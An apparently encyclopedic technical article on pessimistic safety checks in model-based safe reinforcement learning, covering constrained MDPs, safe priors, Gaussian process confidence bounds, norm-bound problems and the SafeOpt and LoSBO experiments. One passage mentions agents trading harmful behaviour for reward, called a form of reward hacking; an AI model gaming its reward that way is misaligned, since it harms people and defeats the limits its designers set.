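# Pessimistic safety conditions in model-based safe exploration

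## The problem of learning by trial within a safety budget

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and observing what follows. Some of these trials do damage. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can gather the data it needs while keeping the damage within a limit its designers set in advance. In one family of methods, the agent learns a model of its surroundings to predict the consequences of its actions. It also estimates how wrong the model might be, and takes an action only if the consequences would be tolerable in the worst case that the data still allow. Researchers call this check pessimistic because it assumes the worst case.

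Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, trained a small remote-controlled racing car to reach a mark behind three tyres without hitting them. The car runs at 60 control steps a second and starts with a driving program that takes a cautious route to the mark. Faster routes pass closer to the tyres. How close the car can safely pass depends on details of grip and steering delay that a simulator reproduces only roughly, so the car has to find the faster routes by driving.

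### Cost, budget and the constrained Markov decision process

At each time step $t$ the car is in a state $s_t$ (its position, heading and speed) and takes an action $a_t$ (a steering angle and a throttle setting). A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the action from the state, possibly at random. The next state follows from the dynamics $f$, which the agent does not know, plus some random noise $\omega_t$:

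$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t .$$

An episode is one run, from a starting position until the car goes back to the start.

Two numbers come with every step. The reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ measures progress on the task. The cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, which is never negative, measures harm: say 1 while the car touches a tyre and 0 otherwise. To get a single figure for a policy, one adds up the costs of a run, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and then averages over the randomness in the starting position, the noise and the policy. The result is the expected total cost:

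$$J_c(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,c(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 c(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big].$$

The expected total reward $J_r(\pi,f)$ has the same form, with $r$ in place of $c$. States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds the cost and a safety budget $d$, and the problem becomes

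$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi,f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi,f) \le d .$$

The discount keeps an endless sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, no policy can accumulate more than $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so a budget above 100 would constrain nothing. Discounting also gives later harm less weight, which is harder to justify. At 60 steps a second, a collision at step 100 happens less than two seconds into the run but counts for only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of a collision at the start. Fixing the length of an episode and adding up the costs without a discount avoids this. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) does so for problems with finitely many states, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) for continuous ones. Wendl and colleagues use the discount in their proofs but measure undiscounted totals in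 their experiments.

The budget also limits only the average cost over runs. Suppose that $d = 2$ and, leaving the discount aside, that a policy completes nine runs in ten without touching anything and scrapes along a tyre for ten steps in the remaining one. Its expected cost is 1, which is within budget, although one run in ten costs five times the budget. Controlling an average makes sense for the applications that Bura and colleagues have in mind, such as the average power that a wireless device radiates or how often a self-driving car brakes. It is much less clear that it makes sense for collisions with people. Setting $d = 0$ would ban all costs, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero with probability 1. But if the noise can push the car anywhere, however rarely, no policy meets that standard. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between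 Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, do require every state that the system enters to be acceptable, which is possible because they assume dynamics without noise.

A simpler design would drop the budget and subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision. But a fast enough run could then offset a collision, and how fast it had to be would depend on the penalty the designer happened to choose. Wendl and colleagues point out that keeping cost and reward separate stops an agent from trading harmful behaviour for better performance, which is one form of what AI safety researchers call reward hacking. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration, and most of the methods discussed here use it.

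### Safe in every episode

So far the constraint applies to a single policy. A learning agent goes through many. Write $\pi_n$ for the policy that the car follows in episode $n$. Safe exploration requires

$$J_c(\pi_n, f) \le d \quad \text{for every episode } n = 1, 2, \dots, N,$$

and there is no matching requirement on the reward. A slow run in episode 3 is an acceptable price for learning. A wrecked car in episode 3 ends the learning, however good the policy of episode 300 would have been.

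Standard algorithms do not meet this requirement. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) identified this as the main reason reinforcement learning had so rarely been used on physical machines outside academia, because the algorithms reach optimal policies only in the long run, and the policies they try along the way may break the machine or hurt someone. Even algorithms built for constrained problems often fail to meet the requirement. For one of them, OptCMDP, the known bound on total constraint violation across $K$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. That may be good enough for battery life, but not for the owner of the car, because the guarantee still allows a serious violation early on, when the agent knows least.

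Yang and colleagues accept that safe exploration is unnecessary when the agent can make its mistakes offline, using a faithful simulator or a very large set of recorded data. They add that such simulators are rare for robots and self-driving cars, which have complicated physics and little task-specific data. A policy from an imperfect simulator still has to adapt on the real machine, where safe exploration is necessary again.

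### Why the agent must know something beforehand

When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated test tasks, it illustrated the goal with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Such a car must get its knowledge of accidents from somewhere other than experience. If the dynamics could be anything, every first action would be disastrous under some possible dynamics, so no policy would pass a worst-case check. For this reason, Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed without prior knowledge.

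The methods assume two things. The first is regularity, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that in a discontinuous system the slightest change to a policy can alter the behaviour drastically, so data from safe driving would carry no information about driving slightly faster. The second is a safe place to start, usually a cautious policy that keeps within the budget, here called the safe prior. Bura and colleagues assume a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and lies strictly below the budget. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy stays below the budget, with some margin, under all the dynamics that seem possible at the outset. An agent needs both, because without a safe prior it has no action it knows is safe to start with, and without regularity it can never justify departing from the safe prior.

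*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, since an untested course of action might always turn out to be better. Assuming the environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, the paper proves that every describable event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens at some point or becomes permanently impossible. The theorem concerns a single lifetime without resets, so it does not apply directly to a car that returns to the start after each run, although a reset does not repair damage to the car. As a remedy, the paper proposes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, which is similar in spirit to using a safe prior. This agent has the weaker guarantee of doing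 at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

### The rule, and where optimism comes in

The central rule in this subject relies on a model and a safe prior. Before each action, the agent uses the model to predict the worst plausible total cost of taking it. The agent takes the action if that total is under budget and otherwise hands over to the safe prior.

The total includes the cost the car has already incurred in the episode, and the prediction assumes that the safe prior drives from the next step onwards. So the car may head for a gap between two tyres as long as the safe prior could take over after the next command and still finish the run within budget, even on the slipperiest floor consistent with the data. Once that stops being true, the safe prior takes over. Dario Amodei and colleagues had sketched the idea in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as "trusted policy oversight",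 which uses a trusted policy and a model of the environment to allow only exploratory actions from which the trusted policy could recover.

The same agents are usually optimistic about reward. Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a standard way to explore in ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent treats an unfamiliar route as if it were as good as the data permit, and tries it. If the route is poor, the agent loses one run's worth of reward and learns that the route is poor. Optimism about cost is dangerous. Bura and colleagues show that an optimistic planner picks the policy together with the most favourable plausible dynamics, and a policy that respects the budget under those dynamics can exceed it under the real ones. For example, the car assumes excellent grip, predicts that a tight line past the tyre will incur no cost, and slides into the tyre. It learns that its assumption was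 wrong only after causing the harm that the budget was supposed to prevent.

An agent that was cautious about reward as well as cost would nearly stop learning, because the safe prior, whose results are already familiar, would almost always look like the best choice. Too much caution about cost can have the same effect. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm that pairs an optimistic reward with a tightened constraint, they found that it kept choosing the baseline policy for long stretches. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the mechanism is plausible, and concern about excessive caution recurs in later work.

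*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) argues that combining pessimism about safety with optimism about exploration is productive. The agent chooses a policy that is safe under all plausible dynamics and leads to an informative state under one particular version of them. When it runs the policy, it either reaches that state and learns there, or departs from the prediction, which also gives it information about the dynamics.

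### From returning home to SOOPER

This report traces the work back to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). Most exploration algorithms then assumed that an agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake, which is false for a helicopter that can crash. The paper defines a policy as safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return home with at least a chosen probability. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or likely. They instead enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check in practice, with a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. They also showed that planning with the average of the plausible models is not enough. Suppose a ramp on the way home is either always passable or never passable, with even odds.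 In the averaged model each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get home, but in reality it has an even chance of never getting there. In a simulation of a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain, an ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, while one with a required return probability of 0.98 covered more ground. An explorer that applied the same 0.98 to the averaged model did as badly as the ordinary one.

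In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) worked on an easier problem and got stronger guarantees. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, uses repeated trials to tune a setting, such as the stimulation pattern of an electrode array in a patient with a spinal cord injury. It starts from settings known to be safe, fits a Gaussian process (a statistical model that supplies error bars), and tries a new setting only when the pessimistic end of the error bars is above a safety threshold. The set of permitted settings grows as data come in. This approach, called safe Bayesian optimisation, is tractable because no trial can leave the system in a state that makes the next choice worse.

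Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the same reasoning to systems that move through states. Their agent explores inside a region from which its current policy provably steers the system back to a target, and that policy takes over whenever the error bars extend outside the region. In simulation, the agent learned to balance a pendulum without letting it fall. The method needs a grid over the state space, which becomes unmanageable as the number of state variables grows. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) moved to constrained Markov decision processes and to tasks with camera images, combining optimism about the dynamics with pessimism about the constraint. Its agent first explores without regard to reward and may perform poorly during that phase.

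SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, drops that separate phase, so the agent pursues the task and gathers information at the same time. During an episode, the agent switches to the safe prior whenever the predicted worst case reaches the budget. In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues, including several of SOOPER's authors, followed with a method that checks the constraint on a finite sample of plausible dynamics. They argued that earlier algorithms, including SOOPER, often tighten the constraint more than safety requires.

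## A dynamics model with calibrated error bars

Each step the car drives adds one data point, with the state and action as the input $z=(s_t,a_t)$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$ as the output. Many methods can learn from such data to predict the next state well on average, but a worst-case check also needs a bound on the prediction error, even at inputs the car has never tried. Gaussian processes are the standard choice because they have provable bounds of this kind. The safety proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER and the sampling method of Vignola and colleagues all build on them.

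### Predicting from nearby data

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define it as a collection of random variables (here the function's values, one for each input) of which any finite number have a joint Gaussian distribution. To specify one, it is enough to fix the mean at every input, usually zero, and the covariance between the values at any two inputs. The kernel $k(z,z')$ supplies the covariance. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

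$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. This puts numbers on the regularity assumption.

Suppose there are $m$ observations $y_i = f(z_i) + \text{noise}$, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_\omega$. Let $K$ be the $m \times m$ matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, $\mathbf{k}(z)$ the list of kernel values between a new input $z$ and each observed one, and $\mathbf{y}$ the list of observations. Conditioning on the data gives another Gaussian process, the posterior, with mean and variance

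$$\mu(z) = \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K+\sigma_\omega^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K+\sigma_\omega^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z).$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance is the prior variance, $k(z,z)$, minus the reduction due to the observations.

Suppose the input has one dimension, $\ell = 1$, $\sigma_\omega = 0.1$, and the only observation is $y=1$ at $z=0$. The matrix is then the number $1 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$, so $\mu(z) = k(0,z)/1.01$ and $\sigma^2(z) = 1 - k(0,z)^2/1.01$. The standard deviation is about 0.10 at $z=0$, the size of the noise. It rises to 0.48 at $z=0.5$ and 0.99 at $z=2$, where the observation barely reduces the uncertainty. A second observation at $z=1$ lowers the standard deviation to 0.19 at $z=0.5$, but only to 0.74 at $z=2$.

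The car's next state has several coordinates, and the usual approach fits a separate Gaussian process to each. The mean before any data need not be zero. Vignola and colleagues start from a prior model, which can be a simulator, and fit the Gaussian process only to the difference between that model and reality.

### Epistemic uncertainty and noise

The posterior standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ measures epistemic uncertainty about the function $f$, not the random disturbance that hits the car at each step. Predicting an actual observation requires adding the noise variance $\sigma_\omega^2$ to $\sigma^2(z)$, as Rasmussen and Williams explain in their chapter *Regression*. After 100 observations at $z=0$ in the example, the standard deviation of $f(0)$ is 0.01, but that of the next observation is still 0.10. More driving reduces the first number but leaves the second at about 0.10. The worst-case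 check takes the worst case over $f$ and averages over the noise.

The variance formula contains the inputs but not the observations $\mathbf{y}$. This helps with planning, because an agent can work out before a run how much the run would shrink its error bars. It also means that a surprising result does not widen them. If the observation at $z=0$ had been 50 instead of 1, the standard deviations would have been the same, even though 50 would be very strong evidence against the model.

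### From error bars to a guarantee

Rasmussen and Williams draw error bars two standard deviations either side of the mean and call the result a 95% region. This is too weak for a safety check because the 95% applies to one input at a time, so among thousands of inputs some bars can easily miss the true value. The 95% is also an average over functions drawn at random from the Gaussian process, whereas the car drives on one particular floor with one set of tyres.

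Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, treat $f$ as fixed and unknown and keep the Gaussian process only as a device for calculation. In place of randomness they assume that $f$ is not too irregular. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, made up of weighted sums of kernel bumps $f(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(z_i,z)$ and the limits of such sums. The norm of such a sum is given by $\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(z_i,z_j)$. The assumption is that $\|f\|_k \le B$ for a known number $B$. It follows that

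$$|f(z)| \le B\sqrt{k(z,z)}, \qquad |f(z)-f(z')| \le B\sqrt{k(z,z)+k(z',z')-2k(z,z')}.$$

With the kernel of the example and $B=2$, the function stays between $-2$ and 2 and can change by at most 0.20 when the input moves by 0.1. A function that drops from 1 to $-1$ over the same distance has a norm of at least 20. So if the car's tyres lose grip abruptly, $B$ has to be large, which makes the bars wide everywhere, even where the tyres grip well. Learning only the error of a simulator can help, because $B$ then has to cover only that error. $B$ is hard to know, and the next section discusses this problem.

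Under this assumption Chowdhury and Gopalan prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all inputs $z$ and all $t \ge 1$ at once,

$$|\mu_{t-1}(z) - f(z)| \le \left(B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}\right)\sigma_{t-1}(z).$$

Here $t$ is the number of observations, and the factor in the large brackets is $\beta_t$. The inputs may depend on everything observed so far, which is essential for an agent that chooses where to drive next based on where it has been.

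The proof bounds two sources of error separately. Without observation noise, the fitted mean would still differ from $f$, by at most $B\sigma_{t-1}(z)$, which gives the first term of $\beta_t$. The square-root term accounts for the noise, which must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. The information gain $\gamma_{t-1}$, defined below, measures how much $t-1$ observations could reveal about $f$, and therefore how much the noise could distort the estimate. To control this distortion, Chowdhury and Gopalan construct a quantity whose average never exceeds 1 and which becomes large only if the noise consistently distorts the estimate. The probability that such a quantity ever exceeds $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, so the error bars are valid throughout learning. The remaining 1 under the root is there because the theorem computes the posterior with $1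 + 2/T$ in place of the noise variance, where $T$ is the total number of observations planned.

For $B = 1$, $R = 1$, $\gamma_{t-1} = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$,

$$\beta_t = 1 + \sqrt{2(10 + 1 + 3.00)} \approx 6.3,$$

about three times the width of the textbook bars. Confidence is cheap: cutting $\delta$ by a factor of 100, to 0.0005, raises $\beta_t$ only to 7.1. A fourfold increase in information gain raises it to 10.4. The formula in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), which introduced this way of widening the bars, was $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_{t-1}\ln^3(t/\delta)}$. At $t = 100$ and with the other numbers unchanged, that comes to about 1,150. A car with bars that wide would hardly ever leave its safe prior. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) has since narrowed the bars further.

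### Information gain

The information gain of a set of $m$ inputs is the mutual information between the function's values there and the noisy observations of them, in other words the amount by which the observations reduce uncertainty about $f$. The maximum information gain is the largest value that any choice of $m$ inputs can produce:

$$\gamma_m = \max_{|A| \le m}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \sigma_\omega^{-2}K_A\right),$$

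where $K_A$ is the kernel matrix of the inputs in $A$. In the running example, one observation yields $\tfrac12\ln 101 \approx 2.31$. Repeating it at the same place adds only 0.34, while a second observation at $z=1$ adds 2.08. If inputs could always be far apart, the gain would grow in proportion to $m$. On a bounded set of states and actions they eventually crowd together, and growth slows down. How much it slows depends on the kernel and on the number $d$ of input dimensions.

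| Kernel | Functions it suits | Growth of $\gamma_m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Straight lines and planes | $d \ln m$ |
| Squared-exponential | Infinitely smooth | $(\ln m)^{d+1}/(\ln\ln m)^d$ |
| Matérn, smoothness $\nu$ | Rougher; smoother as $\nu$ rises | $m^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ |

The rates for the last two kernels took seventeen years to settle. The 2009 paper gave $(\ln m)^{d+1}$ for the squared-exponential kernel and roughly $m^{d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}$ for Matérn kernels. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, lowered the Matérn exponent to the one in the table, up to logarithmic factors. Their argument assumes that certain functions derived from the kernel are uniformly bounded, and Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, know of no proof of this for either kernel. Without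 that assumption, Janz and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant, so the rates can't be improved. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) adds upper bounds for less common kernels, including the rational-quadratic and the piecewise-polynomial.

The exponent matters because new observations shrink $\sigma$ but also raise $\beta$. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that the standard deviations at the inputs tried sum to at most the order of $\sqrt{m\gamma_m}$ after $m$ observations, so their average is at most of order $\sqrt{\gamma_m/m}$. Multiplying by $\beta$, which grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_m}$, gives an average bar of at most order $\gamma_m/\sqrt{m}$. This argument therefore guarantees that the average bar shrinks only if $\gamma_m$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt m$. Linear and squared-exponential kernels meet this condition, as do Matérn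 kernels with $\nu > d/2$. The car has four numbers for its state and two for its action, so $d = 6$ and $\nu$ must exceed 3. The value of 2.5 that Chowdhury and Gopalan use in their experiments is too low. Under the 2009 rate, the same argument would have required $\nu > 21$. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee requires the stricter condition that $\gamma_m^3$ grow more slowly than $m$, which for Matérn kernels means $\nu > d$.

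These rates describe growth at very large $m$ and can mislead at realistic sizes. With $d=6$, going from 36,000 observations to 360,000 multiplies the squared-exponential rate, $(\ln m)^7$, by 4.0 but the Matérn rate with $\nu = 2.5$ by only 3.5, even though the squared-exponential kernel is supposed to be the easy case. The $\ln \ln m$ correction that Janz and colleagues proved lowers the squared-exponential factor to 2.5, which is below the Matérn factor, as expected.

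### The plausible set

After episode $n$ the agent has a posterior mean $\mu_n$, a standard deviation $\sigma_n$ and a factor $\beta_n$. Wendl and colleagues define the plausible set as all the dynamics functions that lie inside the error bars of every episode so far:

$$\mathcal{F}_n = \bigcap_{n'=0}^{n}\left\{\tilde f \,:\, |\tilde f(z) - \mu_{n'}(z)| \le \beta_{n'}\sigma_{n'}(z)\ \text{ for all } z\right\},$$

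with the inequality holding in each coordinate of the state. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $f$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}_n$ for every $n$. This is stricter than calibration in everyday statistics, where a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the truth nine times in ten is doing fine. Here a single miss, at any state and action in any episode, counts as failure, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure for the whole of learning. To cover all $d_s$ coordinates of the state at once, Vignola and colleagues replace $\ln(1/\delta)$ by $\ln(d_s/\delta)$. For the car's four coordinates this adds 1.4 under the root.

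To compute the set for the running example, one needs a $\beta$ that goes with a noise variance of 0.01. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, give one, assembled from earlier results:

$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_\omega}\sqrt{2\left(\tfrac12 \ln\det\left(I+\sigma_\omega^{-2}K\right) + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

For $B = 2$, $R = \sigma_\omega = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the single observation at $z=0$ gives $\beta \approx 5.26$. Before any data, the norm bound confines $f$ to the range from $-2$ to $2$, which serves as $\mathcal{F}_0$.

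| $z$ | Mean | Standard deviation | Range from the observation | Range after intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.47 to 1.51 | 0.47 to 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −1.64 to 3.39 | −1.64 to 2 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.99 | −5.07 to 5.34 | −2 to 2 |

At $z=2$ the new bars are wider than they would be with no data, because $\beta$ has grown and $\sigma$ has barely changed. A second observation at $z=1$ raises $\beta$ to 5.84. The half-width at $z=0.5$ falls from 2.5 to 1.1, but at a distant input such as $z=5$ it rises from 5.3 to 5.8. Without the intersection, an action the agent accepted yesterday could fail today's check just because the car had been driving somewhere else. Intersecting the bars from all episodes prevents this, because new data can then only remove functions from the set. The intersection doesn't increase the probability of error, because the guarantee already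 covers the bars of all episodes jointly.

The definition does not require the functions in $\mathcal{F}_n$ to be smooth, so a function that zigzags between the upper and lower error bars belongs to the set even if its norm is far above $B$. A worst case over $\mathcal{F}_n$ is therefore more pessimistic than the assumptions require.

### Tighter and cheaper bars

The formula that Jagdt and colleagues give suits cautious agents better than Chowdhury and Gopalan's 2017 formula, because it uses the information gain of the inputs actually visited instead of the maximum over all possible inputs. In the example, ten observations at $z=0$ have a gain of 3.5, which gives $\beta = 5.6$, while ten observations far apart would have a gain of 23, which gives $\beta = 9.2$. An agent that mostly repeats the route of its safe prior collects data of the first sort, but a bound based on the maximum would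 give it the larger $\beta$ anyway.

Computing time is a harder problem. Fitting an exact Gaussian process to $m$ points takes time proportional to $m^3$. At 60 steps a second, ten minutes of driving produce 36,000 points and a matrix with 1.3 billion entries. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 measurements from a robot arm with seven joints, and to predict the torque at one joint they used an approximation built on 4,096 of the points. It left 1.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 7.5% for linear regression and 10.4% for a model based on rigid-body physics. But an approximation that predicts well does not guarantee valid error bars, and according to Jagdt and colleagues, none of the existing approximations had error bars that hold at all inputs at once.

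In August 2026 they supplied one that does. A kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs is a weighted mixture of cosine waves. Jagdt and colleagues place the frequencies on a fixed grid and keep those with the largest weights, which turns the Gaussian process into a linear model with $M$ coefficients. Fitting then takes time proportional to $M^3$, and each prediction takes time proportional to $M$, however much data there is. They add the loss from the discarded waves to the error bars:

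$$|f(z)-\mu(z)| \le |f(z) - Pf(z)| + \beta\,\sigma(z),$$

where $Pf$ is the part of $f$ that the retained waves can represent, and $\beta$ has an extra term for the effect of the discarded part on the fit. For the squared-exponential case they prove an explicit limit on $|f - Pf|$, which depends on $B$ and shrinks as the number of waves grows.

They tested the method in simulation, on a controller that explores the dynamics of an inverted pendulum within safety limits. Over 50 runs, it gathered about as much information as it did with an exact Gaussian process, and its computing time hardly depended on the initial number of data points. But the pendulum has only three input dimensions. With $d$ input dimensions, the number of grid frequencies inside a given radius grows roughly as the radius to the power $d$, so much of the reduction in computing time could disappear for the car, which has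 six. The experiments with SOOPER avoid this problem by using an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, but none of the theorems above covers such ensembles.

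## When the error bars are wrong

If the true dynamics lie outside the plausible set, the worst case over that set can be less severe than what actually happens, so the agent may accept actions it should reject. It gets no warning, because its only measure of uncertainty is the same error bars that are too narrow. With a Gaussian process, this can happen because $B$ is too small, the kernel is unsuitable, someone set $\beta$ by hand, or the environment has changed. The neural networks that replace Gaussian processes in larger problems have other weaknesses.

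### A bound that data cannot supply

Suppose the agent observes the value 1, without noise, at both $z=0$ and $z=1$. With the kernel of the running example, the smallest-norm function through the two points has norm 1.1. A function that passes through both points but dips to $-1$ halfway between them fits the data equally well, and its norm is at least 12.1. So $B$ must be at least 1.1, but the data don't rule out 12.1 or any larger number. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that, in general, finite data yield only a lower bound on the norm.

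Engineering knowledge does not help much either. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. An engineer may know how sharply a car can turn, but not the norm of its dynamics in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The proofs of Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues nevertheless assume a known bound $B$ on this norm.

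The norm also depends on the kernel, whose length scale practitioners usually fit to the same data. Early on, those data come from the safe prior's cautious driving, where the car responds smoothly, so the fitted length scale may be too long for driving near the limit of grip. In the running example with one observation, raising $\ell$ from 1 to 4 lowers the standard deviation at $z=2$ from 0.99 to 0.48 without any new data. Too long a length scale can even put the true function outside the kernel's space altogether, and then no $B$ is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt, the safe tuning algorithm of Sui and colleagues, with a length scale four times too long, and about one run in ten broke the safety limit. (They report 12.57% over all runs but 9.43% for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so the exact rate is unclear.)

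### What happens when people set beta by hand

The proven $\beta$ is often so large that the algorithm barely explores. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had instead used a rule of thumb, such as setting $\beta$ to a constant 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect on the error bars, they generated 100 random functions of norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. They gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel and length scale and set $\beta = 2$. On average, the function left the error bars somewhere in 27% of the data sets. The data covered only a quarter of the range they checked, so much of the test was extrapolation, but an exploring agent also has to extrapolate.

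They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. A run failed if any trial fell below the safety threshold. With a proven $\beta$, the permitted failure probability $\delta$ was 1%. Performance is on a scale from 0 at the threshold to 100 at the function's maximum.

| Method | Failed runs, average | Failed runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
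|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75 |
| SafeOpt, proven $\beta$, $B = 2.5$ (too small) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76 |
| SafeOpt, proven $\beta$, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45 |
| SafeOpt, proven $\beta$, $B = 20$ (too large) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90 |

With $B = 2.5$, the average failure rate is below the promised 1%, so pooling all the functions would have hidden the problem. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and for one of them it failed in more than 13% of runs. Choosing a larger $B$ for safety can prevent runs from starting, as happened in two thirds of them when $B$ was twice the true value.

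LoSBO, the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. It needs a limit $L$ on how steeply the function can change and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After observing $y$ at a setting $x$, it permits a new setting $x'$ if

$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge h,$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold. With $y=1$, $E=0.1$, $L=2$ and $h=0$, it may move by up to 0.45. The Gaussian process only chooses among the permitted settings, so a bad $\beta$ wastes trials but harms nobody. If both limits are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty.

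A maximum slope is easier for an engineer to interpret than $B$. But in the experiments, $L$ was calculated from the true function and increased by 10%, and the true function is unknown in practice. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding a valid limit is not trivial. The theorem does not cover Gaussian noise, because Gaussian noise has no maximum size. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores well.

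### Attempts to estimate the norm

The same research group concluded in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as these algorithms depend on a norm bound. Two later papers try to estimate the norm instead.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate random functions that fit the observations, compute their norms, and choose a $B$ near the top of the ranking. With 64 such functions, their theorem gives 99% confidence that $B$ is large enough with probability at least 90%. The theorem assumes that the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The designer chooses how to generate those functions, including how large their random bumps can be. So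 the designer still has to guess, although guessing a distribution may be easier than guessing $B$.

Wenzel and colleagues sample the function on finer and finer grids, record how the norm of the fitted function grows, and extrapolate to the limit. This requires noise-free measurements that are safe to take anywhere, and a function somewhat smoother than it must be to belong to the kernel's space. The method does not cover the squared-exponential kernel. It suits approximating the output of a slow computer program, but not safe exploration with a car, which cannot safely try every action on a fine grid.

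According to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), most Bayesian optimisation algorithms still fix $\beta$ at a constant.

### Drift

All these bounds assume that $f$ stays the same, but tyres wear and batteries weaken. Surprising observations do not widen a Gaussian process's error bars. Intersecting the bars from all episodes makes this problem worse, because bars that were correct for new tyres can keep excluding the dynamics of worn ones as long as the agent uses those bars.

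*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adds time to the kernel's inputs, so that old observations count for less. If the time part is also squared-exponential, an observation at $z=0$ that is two time scales old leaves a standard deviation of 0.99 there, the same as a current observation two length scales away. The designer now has to know how fast the environment changes and still needs a norm bound. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025), for example, uses a kernel with time as an input and assumes a known $B$.

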